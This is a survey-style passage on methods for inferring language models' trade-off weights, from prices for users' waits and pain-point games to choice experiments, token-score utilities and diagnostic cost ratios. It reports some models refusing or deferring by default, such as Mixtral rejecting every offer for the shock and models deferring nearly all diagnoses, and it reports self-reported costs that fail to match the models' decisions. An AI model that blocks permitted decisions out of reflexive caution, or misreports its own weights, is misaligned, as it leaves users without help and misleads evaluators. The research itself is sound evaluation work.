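The researchers offered 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and took the sum at the 50% point of a fitted logit curve as the price. Only the sum changed between the offers used to estimate each price, unlike in choice experiments that estimate willingness to pay.

| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
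| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

The price of an hour's wait differs by a factor of 55 between models. Most of the prices come from a sharp switch from "No" to "Yes", so the models usually had an indifference point for a given prompt. But Cedro and colleagues didn't ask the models to exchange one discomfort for another, so we don't know whether the prices are consistent with each other. Claude's price for the hour of hunger is eleven times its price for the shock, which implies that it should let a user take the shock to get food an hour sooner. Offering Claude that exchange directly would have been a chain check.

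The prices also depend heavily on wording. GPT-4o's price for the wait had a standard deviation of only €0.30 within one prompt, but the price fell to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person and rose to €10.88 when the prompt was in Dutch. Claude's price rose to €29.99 in Dutch and fell to €5.94 in Chinese. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered all six prices, Claude's and Llama's only slightly.

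Llama required €0.96 to accept a one-hour wait, whether the user was a man or a woman and whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. It also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, so this amount isn't an hourly rate. Llama may have accepted any sum above roughly a euro. With the prompt in Chinese, it turned down every sum up to €1,000.

Some refusals make little sense as trade-offs. Every model, in at least one scenario, tended to reject money that came with no inconvenience, such as a refund for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. People are wary of free money for the same reason, but a "No" can then reflect a suspected catch instead of the value of the user's time. DeepSeek also tended to reject round sums of €10, €100 and €1,000 for waiting. A logit curve can't fit this pattern, because it rises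 steadily with the sum. Both problems were less common when models reasoned before answering, but the point at which they switched from rejecting to accepting was also less clear.

### The same hour in 193 countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) later used the waiting scenario to test newer models. It changed only the user's country and offered between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute wait, using three wordings of the prompt.

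Two of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, gave similar prices for all three wordings. Their prices also followed local incomes, which accounted for 82% and 84% of the variation between countries. GLM-5.2's price averaged $1.10 for users in African countries and $6.30 for users in European ones. Both models seem to be responding to what an hour's work earns where the user lives, which is relevant, but an African user may object to an assistant that values her time at about a sixth of the European price. He, Goethals and colleagues take no position on which approach is fair.

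The other three models were less stable. With two of the wordings, Mistral Large 3's average prices ranged from $9 to $18 across continents. With the third, its switching point was above $25 for all 193 countries, and the researchers recorded it as $25. Claude Haiku 4.5's switching point was also above $25 for most countries with that wording. In these cases, $25 is the highest amount offered, not an indifference point, so averages that include it, such as the study's $13.10 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Africa, are hard to interpret.

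A pilot for the study suggests that varying the sums offered is an easy way to detect unreliable prices. If a model switches cleanly at one amount, almost any reasonable set of sums should locate it. When the researchers changed the number and spacing of the sums, DeepSeek's price for a Swiss user stayed between $8.50 and $10. Mistral's price for an Afghan user was $12.30 with 20 evenly spaced sums, but above $25 with 49 sums on a logarithmic scale.

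### Thresholds that are missing or don't move

Even a clean threshold may be unrelated to what the model gains or loses. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in a bargaining game where the responder could accept or reject each offer from a fixed schedule. In the standard game, the responder always gets more by accepting than by rejecting. In another version, the responder was guaranteed 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40.

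Only one model set its threshold where the guarantee required. Two moved theirs in the right direction but not far enough, two moved in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold. One of those three accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Another model acquired a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and set it at the level typical of people rather than the level that would have earned it the most. The study calls such a threshold a memorised boundary. An average rejection rate would not show any of these differences.

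For the records system, the evaluator can run a similar test by changing the number of people each offer spares from a wait. If a model accepts up to 1,200 exposed records to spare 100 people, it should accept about 2,400 to spare 200, assuming straight-line value functions. If its threshold stays at 1,200, the apparent rate falls from 12 records per person to 6, and the model is reacting only to the number of records. The evaluator can also include an offer that spares 100 people with no extra exposure, since a model that rejects it isn't weighing privacy against delay.

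Refusals need to be recorded separately from prices. Mixtral rejected every sum up to €1,000 for the electric shock. It may have a price above €1,000, or it may follow a rule against agreeing to pain on someone else's behalf, and more offers in the same range can't show which. Cedro and colleagues counted the refusal as €1,000 when they averaged Mixtral's prices over the four scenarios, which gave €252.72, although none of the other three prices was above €8.

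Studies of delayed payments have the same difficulty. In a common formula, a sum A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, where k measures impatience. Using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated that k was below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to people. When asked to reason before answering, a 4-billion-parameter model became less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

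A questionnaire of this kind can return a value of k even when the answers don't follow the formula. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the sums and the delays, and looked for the combinations at which models chose the later payment half the time. In most models, the rate of choosing the later payment did not change with the sums and delays as expected. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required a larger premium for a longer delay, but its indifference points depended on whether its reasoning mode was on.

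### Points against pain

The 50% method that Cedro and colleagues used comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). Biologists sometimes test whether an animal will put up with something unpleasant for a reward, as one piece of evidence about whether it feels pain. Keeling and colleagues adapted this test for nine language models, but stressed that the results would not settle whether a model feels anything.

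In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The goal is to get as many points as possible, but according to the prompt, picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. The model can avoid the pain by picking 2 and scoring one point less. The researchers ran the game 50 times at each intensity.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the extra point when the pain was mild and gave it up when the pain was stronger. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity, so they had no indifference point. In a second experiment, the game offered pleasure for picking 2, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 picked 3 almost every time, however great the pleasure.

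Describing the pain in words also gave inconsistent results. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models didn't rank the words as intended. An indifference point is hard to interpret unless the model ranks the amounts in the same order as the evaluator, so it is safer to describe amounts with numbers than with adjectives.

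The game always put a single point at stake. A model that gives up one point at intensity 5 might tolerate intensity 8 for 30 points, or it might avoid anything above 5 whatever the reward. Only the first behavior would be a trade-off, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the second.

Keeling and colleagues also suggested that a model with flat responses might still represent how intense the pain is, with safety training overriding that information. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for such a representation in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. The model avoided the painful option almost completely, whether the prompt gave the intensity in numbers or in words. Yet a linear formula could recover the stated intensity from its internal activations, with an R² of up to 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because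 Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored the formula on the same prompts, with only ten numbered intensities.

They then tested whether this kind of information affects the choice. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations for pleasure prompts and for pain prompts, and added multiples of that difference as the model processed a prompt. At the most sensitive place they found, the largest changes raised the chance of picking 2 rather than 3 from about 78% to 96% in one direction and lowered it to 28% in the other. Small changes had almost no effect. At another place in the network, they replaced the activations with the average for pain or for pleasure, and the choice didn't change at all. Gemma's activations may well reflect how much pain the prompt describes, but there is little evidence that the amount affects its choice.

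## Choice experiments that vary several attributes

A choice experiment varies several attributes at once, whereas most studies of indifference points vary one amount at a time, as He and colleagues did with the payment for an hour's wait. The respondent chooses between complete options, such as two hotel rooms or two designs for the records system, without stating a weight, a ratio or a matching amount, and the analyst infers the weights from the choices.

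### From choices to weights

For the records system, the analyst picks several levels of exposure, waiting and cost, and combines them into designs. The levels must vary independently. If the cheaper designs always exposed more records, a model that kept choosing them might give cost a lot of weight or privacy very little, and its choices wouldn't show which. The analyst also leaves out pairs in which one design is better on every attribute, because they involve no trade-off.

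The next step is to fit a logit model to the answers:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

V = β_E × exposure + β_W × waiting + β_C × cost

Each coefficient β is the change in a design's value when that attribute rises by one unit. Rearranging the first formula gives

ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = V_A − V_B

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0 when the model picks A half the time, 1 when it picks A 73% of the time, and 2 when it picks A 88% of the time. Suppose a model answers three kinds of question as follows.

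| First design compared with the second | Picks the first design | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fewer records exposed, £1 million more expensive | 62% | 0.5 |
| 200 fewer people waiting, £1 million more expensive | 67% | 0.7 |
| 2,000 fewer records exposed, 100 more people waiting | 60% | 0.4 |

Let e be the value of exposing 1,000 fewer records, w the value of sparing 100 people a wait, and c the value of saving £1 million. The answers give three equations, 2e − c = 0.5, 2w − c = 0.7 and 2e − w = 0.4. The solution is e = 0.5, w = 0.6 and c = 0.5. All three have a negative sign as coefficients in V, because more exposure, waiting or cost makes a design worse.

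Willingness to pay for an improvement is its coefficient divided by minus the price coefficient. Sparing 100 people the wait is therefore worth 0.6/0.5 = £1.2 million, or £12,000 per person, and protecting a record is worth £1,000. Dividing w by e shows that sparing one person the wait is worth as much as protecting 12 records. To get trade-off weights, the analyst multiplies the size of each coefficient by its attribute's range, which gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 for exposure, 5 × 0.6 = 3 for waiting and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for cost. Dividing these by their total of 9 gives weights of 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111. They match the official's weights, although the analyst never asked the model to state a weight.

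Three kinds of question are the minimum, but a real experiment uses hundreds of different pairs. A computer then finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely, and the analyst can check how well one set of coefficients fits all the answers or predicts choices left out of the fit.

Pairwise preference probing estimates a separate utility for each outcome, whereas every answer in a choice experiment helps to estimate the same few coefficients. These coefficients are already rates per record, per person or per pound. If the additive formula doesn't hold, the analyst has to add terms for combinations of attributes.

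### Four principles of medical ethics

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring weights on moral values. It uses choices in 50 clinical dilemmas to fit weights for four principles that medical ethicists deliberately leave unranked: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly).

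Each case has two medically reasonable recommendations. In one case, a doctor can recommend holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Neither recommendation is allowed to be better on all the principles. A language model helped draft the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates.

The researchers coded a recommendation as +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. They subtracted one recommendation's codes from the other's to get a difference d for each principle, then fitted

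log-odds = w_A d_A + w_B d_B + w_N d_N + w_J d_J

Twelve models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician. Twenty-five US physicians, most recruited through academic medical centres, answered each case once. Neither group saw the codes.

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. Each model nearly always gave the same recommendation when asked about a case again, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. In their written explanations, the models usually discussed principles on both sides before making the same recommendation again.

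Chandak and colleagues could reject the hypothesis of equal weights for 10 of the 12 models and for the physicians as a group. They converted the weights into shares that sum to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four models were further from the group's profile than 95% of individual physicians. The other eight were within the range of those 95%. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

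However, the shares are not trade-off weights, because they depend on how consistently someone chooses as well as on the ratios between the weights. The formula for converting weights to shares is πᵥ = exp(wᵥ/0.262) / Σ exp(w/0.262). Suppose one decision-maker has a weight of 0.4 on autonomy and 0.2 on each of the other principles, while another has weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Both would make the same exchanges between principles, but autonomy's share is 42% for the first and 61% for the second.

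The codes also don't measure how serious each conflict is. A recommendation that overrides a patient's minor preference and one that overrides a refusal of surgery could both score −1 on autonomy. A fitted weight therefore describes the typical autonomy conflict in these 50 cases, and we can't use it to estimate how much harm a model would accept to respect a given wish.

The codes are also partly a matter of opinion. Eight physicians recoded the cases without seeing the original codes, and pairs of them agreed on 59% of the codes. With the new codes, the top principle stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only two. The comparison with physicians changed less, with GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still the furthest from the group and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large the closest. So the evidence that some models depart from this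 panel of physicians is fairly good, but the evidence for any one model's ranking of the principles is much weaker.

Another experiment tested whether three of the models were responding to the ethical content. Rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of their decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original text. Reversing the ethical meaning of those sentences changed 23%. The reversal clearly had an effect, but more than three-quarters of the decisions stayed the same, so other details of the cases may have determined many of them.

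### What a harbour view is worth

Consumer choices have real units, which makes the weights easier to interpret. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They randomly sorted all 480 possible rooms into 240 pairs and asked about each pair in both orders.

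Four smaller models gave unusable results. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, always chose the first room. For the three larger models, the table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, first for the original order and then for the swapped order. The attributes and the figures in the last column come from a 2015 choice experiment that Masiero and colleagues ran with people.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
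|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |

All three models ranked club access highest in both orders, but the amounts are less reliable. Swapping the order of the rooms tripled GPT-4o's value for the view and cut Llama's by more than half, even though the fitted formula includes a constant for a preference for the first or second room listed.

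The models also valued a feature more when its description was longer. When Reusens and colleagues removed the explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by about half in all three models. Adding sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some of this is reasonable, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not. But a hotel could get more bookings from these models by writing more about a feature, without offering anything extra.

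Information about the user sometimes made the calculation fail. When the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. It was following a rule, so its choices couldn't be used to estimate what a view was worth. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheaper room more than 95% of the time, and the few remaining choices produced odd values, such as −HK$190 for club access in Llama's case.

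The opposite problem arose when the user's company was paying. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night. Gemini gave price almost no weight, as the prompt encouraged, so the calculation divided by a price coefficient close to zero, and the result should not be read as a sum Gemini was offering. When the prompt also included three earlier bookings in which the user chose the more expensive room, the price coefficient became positive, and willingness to pay could no longer be interpreted.

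### Decisiveness and taste

Two models whose coefficients have the same ratios have the same exchange rates, but the one with larger coefficients chooses more decisively. In the records example, design A exposes 3,000 fewer records than design B but makes 200 more people wait, so its advantage is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. A model with those coefficients picks A 57% of the time. If all its coefficients were four times as large, the advantage would be 1.2 and it would pick A 77% of the time, but one person's wait would still count as much as 12 exposed records.

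*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) separated taste from decisiveness for 28 models that booked rooms from a pool of 179 real New York hotels. Five small models picked the first listing at least 88% of the time, so their choices revealed little else. Among the rest, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to choose more decisively, but capability didn't predict their taste.

For 20 models with precise enough estimates, Kireyev calculated the dollar value of one extra point on a ten-point review scale for a $250 room. It ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. Within the GPT-5.4 family, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for Mini and $500 for Nano. Given the same pairs of rooms, GPT-5.4 chose rooms that averaged $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's choices averaged $393. Most estimates for people, based on hotel prices and real bookings, are between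 $0 and about $60, although those studies measure somewhat different things.

Six of the models repeated the task with the prompt in different formats. Presenting the hotels as structured data made Qwen3 4B much less decisive. Its price coefficient shrank from −1.56 to −0.39 and its review coefficient from 0.80 to 0.32. The estimated value of a review point rose from $128 to $203, but this change was within the margin of error.

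Other changes of format did affect taste. When the prompt described the client as value-conscious, all six models placed a higher dollar value on a review point, and Gemma 2 9B's tripled from $70 to $215. Asking for reasoning before the choice lowered this value for all five models tested, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147. Kireyev concludes that the format changes how decisively a model chooses and the resulting dollar values, but not the direction of its preferences. The signs of the coefficients did stay the same, and the order of the models roughly did. But each dollar value is one coefficient divided by another, which cancels out decisiveness, so the changes in dollar values mean that the trade-offs changed too.

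The fitted values did predict choices in a new setting. When the list had five hotels instead of two, the model picked the formula's top-rated hotel 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Time on the road and years of life

In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank 13 driving routes that differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. A full ranking contains many choices, since the first route is chosen over the other 12, the second over the remaining 11, and so on. The researchers fitted a version of the logit model for rankings and divided the time coefficient by the cost coefficient to estimate the value of an hour of travel time. The result was $7.92, within the inflation-adjusted range of $6.02 to $10.56 from an earlier study that gave people the same routes.

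The agreement is less impressive when the tolls change. Yan and colleagues also used five sets of routes. Travel times were the same in every set, but tolls in the most expensive set were five times those in the cheapest. Their regression implies that, for a woman in her twenties with a degree, earning $25 an hour and travelling on business, GPT-4o valued an hour at about $11 in the cheapest set and $43 in the most expensive.

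The estimate would have stayed the same if GPT-4o had a fixed value of time, and would have risen exactly fivefold if it had ignored the size of the tolls and always given the same ranking. It rose nearly fourfold, so the final figure depended heavily on the tolls the researchers chose. Estimates for people also rise with the prices offered, which Yan and colleagues count as a similarity. Even so, this dependence means we could not apply the $7.92 rate to a different set of roads.

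GPT-4o's answers also responded less to income than people's do. Doubling the traveller's wage raised the value of an hour by only 12% to 20%.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) apply the method to choices between lives. They wrote 28 life stories and varied the person's income, age at death, hardship at work, health and year of birth. They showed pairs of stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, who made 29,748 of the choices in the analysis. The Americans chose the life they would prefer for themselves.

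GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This could be only because people answer more erratically than the model. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. Its trade-offs between income and longevity, and between income and hardship, were within 50% of the human estimates. The researchers collected GPT-5.4's answers before the human results were published, so it couldn't have learned them in training.

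A margin of 50% is wide. If people would give up $10,000 for something, any estimate from $5,000 to $15,000 falls within it. Abdel Haq and colleagues were also testing how well a model can stand in for people, so GPT-5.4's answers are predictions of what Americans want. A model could predict those preferences accurately but weigh the attributes differently when it acts for an agency.

### Reading utilities from token scores

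All these studies estimate values from answers. With an open model, a researcher can also look at the numbers that produce the answer. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this conversion is mathematically the same as the logit model of choice. For token i with score uᵢ,

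P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If the options are A and B, it follows that

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (u_A − u_B)/τ

The model behaves as if it added a random amount to each score and picked the token with the highest total. Economists have described human choice this way since the 1970s, but they have to estimate a person's utilities. With a language model, the difference between the two scores corresponds to the difference in utility, and anyone with access to the model can read it directly.

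This helps when a model gives the same answer every time, because the scores still show how large the gap is.

However, the formula holds for any token, including the next word of a poem. A model biased toward the letter A would also have a score gap. The scores work as utilities only if they depend on what the letters stand for, and if a given difference in utility produces the same gap in every prompt. Buchanan and Foster therefore ran six tests on 12 models. The models chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how much the return might vary. They had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The researchers read the scores of seven open models directly and estimated the preferences of five closed ones, mostly from repeated answers.

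| Test | What a model does if it passes | Range of scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Gives all its probability to the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favours a over c if it favours a over b and b over c | 0.857–1.000 |
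| Continuity | Passes through a tie as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

After the researchers corrected for position, the models did very well on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, which depend only on which portfolio has the higher score. Most models did badly on at least one of the other two tests, reflexivity and independence, which depend on the size of the gap between the scores. On the independence test, a score of 0.122 for a single comparison would mean that the worthless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 15.

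Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a β above zero means that the model dislikes risk. All 12 models were risk averse. The estimates were 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models, 0.004 for Gemma 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.005 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B, 0.007 for GPT-4o, 0.008 for Gemma 2, 0.009 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.011 for Ministral 3.

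Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has a standard deviation of 40%. Under the formula, the larger Qwen 3 model would switch to the riskier portfolio once its expected return reached about 12%, while GPT-4o would switch at about 18%.

For some models, the estimate depended heavily on the wording of the question. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with the figures in a compact layout, and again with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose".

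| Model | β, original wording | β, compact layout | β, neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Ministral looks the most risk-averse of the 12 with the original wording but is close to Gemma 4 with the other two. Llama 3.1 8B becomes almost indifferent to risk in the compact layout. The published standard errors are very small because they cover only the fit to one wording. Letting four models reason first lowered β for two of them and raised it for the other two, and all four became more biased towards one position. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen β, which provides a separate test of their method.

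### Strength of preference near a tie

The models' order of preference was therefore fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences shifted with the position of the options and the presence of irrelevant ones. These shifts would affect an exchange rate, which depends on how strong the preferences are, but would matter little for a ranking.

Position bias decided some real trade-offs between portfolios, though Buchanan and Foster point out that it costs an investor nothing when the two portfolios are identical. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that involved a trade-off and in 42% of pairs that were equally good according to the fitted formula.

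Near-ties are the most useful questions for estimating an exchange rate, but they are also the ones where an option's position most influences the answer. They are useful because an exchange rate describes a tie, and because answers near a tie carry the most information. The information in a yes-or-no answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model picks a given option. This product is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it picks one option 99% of the time. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster recommend asking a broad first round of questions, then a second round close to the estimated ties.

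Part of the bias is easy to remove. In the earlier example of a model that prefers x by 0.5 and has a bias of 2 towards the first option, averaging the choice frequencies over both orders shrank the preference to 0.08. Buchanan and Foster average the gaps instead. The gap in favour of x is 2.5 when x comes first and −1.5 when it comes second, so the average is the correct 0.5. This works if the bias is the same for both orders of a pair. Using a single constant in the formula is riskier because it assumes the same bias for every pair, and Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on one set of portfolios and the second position on another.

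The effect of an irrelevant third option is harder to correct for. Suppose the model in the records example is choosing whether to spare 100 people a wait by exposing more records. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, it is indifferent at 1,200 records. Suppose also that adding a third design, worse than both, shifts the log-odds by 0.5 towards the more private design. The model is then indifferent at 200 records, and the apparent rate falls from 12 records per wait to 2. A shift of 0.5 would score about 0.76 on the independence test, and eight of the 12 models scored lower.

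The same shift changes the exchange rate less when a model is more decisive. If all the coefficients were four times as large, the rate would fall only to 9.5. The independence scores can therefore be misleading about exchange rates. Gemma 4 has the worst score and Llama 3.1 8B the best, but one percentage point of return moves Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. A shift that matches Gemma's average score is therefore worth about 1.8 percentage points of return, and one that matches Llama's is worth about 4.

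The scores also measure only the size of the shifts, not their direction. If the direction varied from pair to pair, the shifts would partly cancel out in a large experiment, and the estimated rate would still be roughly right. An evaluator can test whether the estimated rate is affected by adding a clearly worse third design to half of the questions about the records system and estimating the number of records per wait separately for each half.

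## Inferring weights from decisions under uncertainty

In the previous section's choice experiments, the model knew the outcome of each option, but many real decisions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose the model in the records example also answers requests for personal files, and a few of the requests come from impostors. Releasing a file to an impostor exposes a record, while delaying a genuine request to check it makes someone wait needlessly. The model can't be sure who is asking, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks the requester is to be an impostor, as well as on how it weighs exposure against waiting.

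An evaluator who sees only a model's decision can't tell whether the model's beliefs or its values led to it. If the model releases a file to an impostor, it may have misjudged the risk that the requester was an impostor, or it may have judged that risk correctly and given little weight to the harm of exposing the file. Better detection of impostors would fix only the first problem. The evaluator therefore asks for the probability that the requester is an impostor in one prompt and the decision in another, then uses both to infer the weights.

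### From a threshold to a cost ratio

Let p be the probability that the request comes from an impostor. The cost ratio R says how bad a missed impostor is compared with a false alarm, so if a false alarm costs 1, a missed impostor costs R. Releasing the file has an expected cost of p × R, and holding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Holding is better when pR > 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + R)

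The threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, 0.167 when R is 5, and 0.091 when R is 10. When R is 0.1, so that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.909.

The cost ratio R is how bad it is to release a file to an impostor relative to making a person wait wrongly. The official considers one wrongful wait as bad as 12 exposed records, so for a file with a single record R is 1/12, and she should hold the request only if the chance of an impostor exceeds 92%. For a file with 100 people's records, R is 100/12, or 8.3, and the threshold falls to 11%.

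The formula also works in reverse. If a model starts holding requests at a probability of t, its cost ratio is (1 − t)/t. A model that starts holding requests for the file of 100 records at 25% has a ratio of 3, so it treats one wrongful wait as equal to about 33 exposed records.

The calculation requires the model's own probability. If a model assigns the risk a probability of 20% and releases the file, its R must be below 4. If it assigns 5%, the same decision means only that R is below 19.

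### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this approach to medical diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or (for crying infants) colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from patient and survey records, and the paediatric fever and colic cases came from probability networks that clinicians had specified.

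1. The model read a description of a patient and gave the probability that the patient had the condition.
2. In a separate context, it read the same description and answered whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If it said it couldn't, the researchers counted the answer as a deferral.
3. They fitted three costs to the answers: c_FP for a false alarm, c_FN for a missed case and c_D for deferring.

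| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the condition | (1 − p) × c_FP |
| Rule it out | p × c_FN |
| Defer | c_D |

If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed case 5 and deferring 0.3, the action with the lowest expected loss is to rule the condition out when its probability p is below 0.06, diagnose it when p is above 0.7, and defer in between. Real answers are noisier than this, so the researchers fitted the losses with a logit model. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful.

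They also asked each model directly for the costs, both for the condition in general and for particular patients. In other runs, the decision prompt included the model's own probability from step 1, the true probability, or a set of costs to use. The table shows how often the model's decision had the lowest expected cost under the relevant probability and costs.

| Source of the costs | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
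|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's report, in general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Model's report, for each patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Fitted to decisions, plain prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Fitted, own probability in the prompt | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted, true probability in the prompt | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
| Fitted, requested costs in the prompt | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |

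The costs the models reported predicted their decisions poorly. All four configurations gave a missed case more weight, relative to a false alarm, in their reports than in their decisions. But the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be", which asks for a recommendation. A doctor might likewise recommend one ratio for a hospital's guidelines and apply another in her own practice. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the models don't know their own weights. The next section covers experiments that test this more directly by using training to plant the weights.

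The comparison also favours the fitted costs, because the researchers evaluated them on the same decisions they had used to fit them, whereas the self-reports were not fitted to those decisions. This advantage is probably modest, since the researchers adjusted only three costs and had about 200 patients per task.

A bigger problem is that constant answers are easy to fit. With the plain prompt, some models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero reproduces that behaviour without showing how the model compares missed cases with false alarms. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the diabetes decisions and the reported costs matched none, as we would expect if it nearly always took one action. The wording may also have encouraged deferral. A model that answers "No" when asked whether it *can* make a decision may be following a habit of caution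 about medical advice, which would appear in the fit as a low cost of deferring.

### A probability in the prompt changes the costs

Adding a probability to the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also made models defer less, so the fit gave deferring a higher penalty relative to a wrong diagnosis. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which added no evidence about the patient. The penalties fitted in these runs, though very consistent, therefore don't describe how the same model decides without being given a probability.

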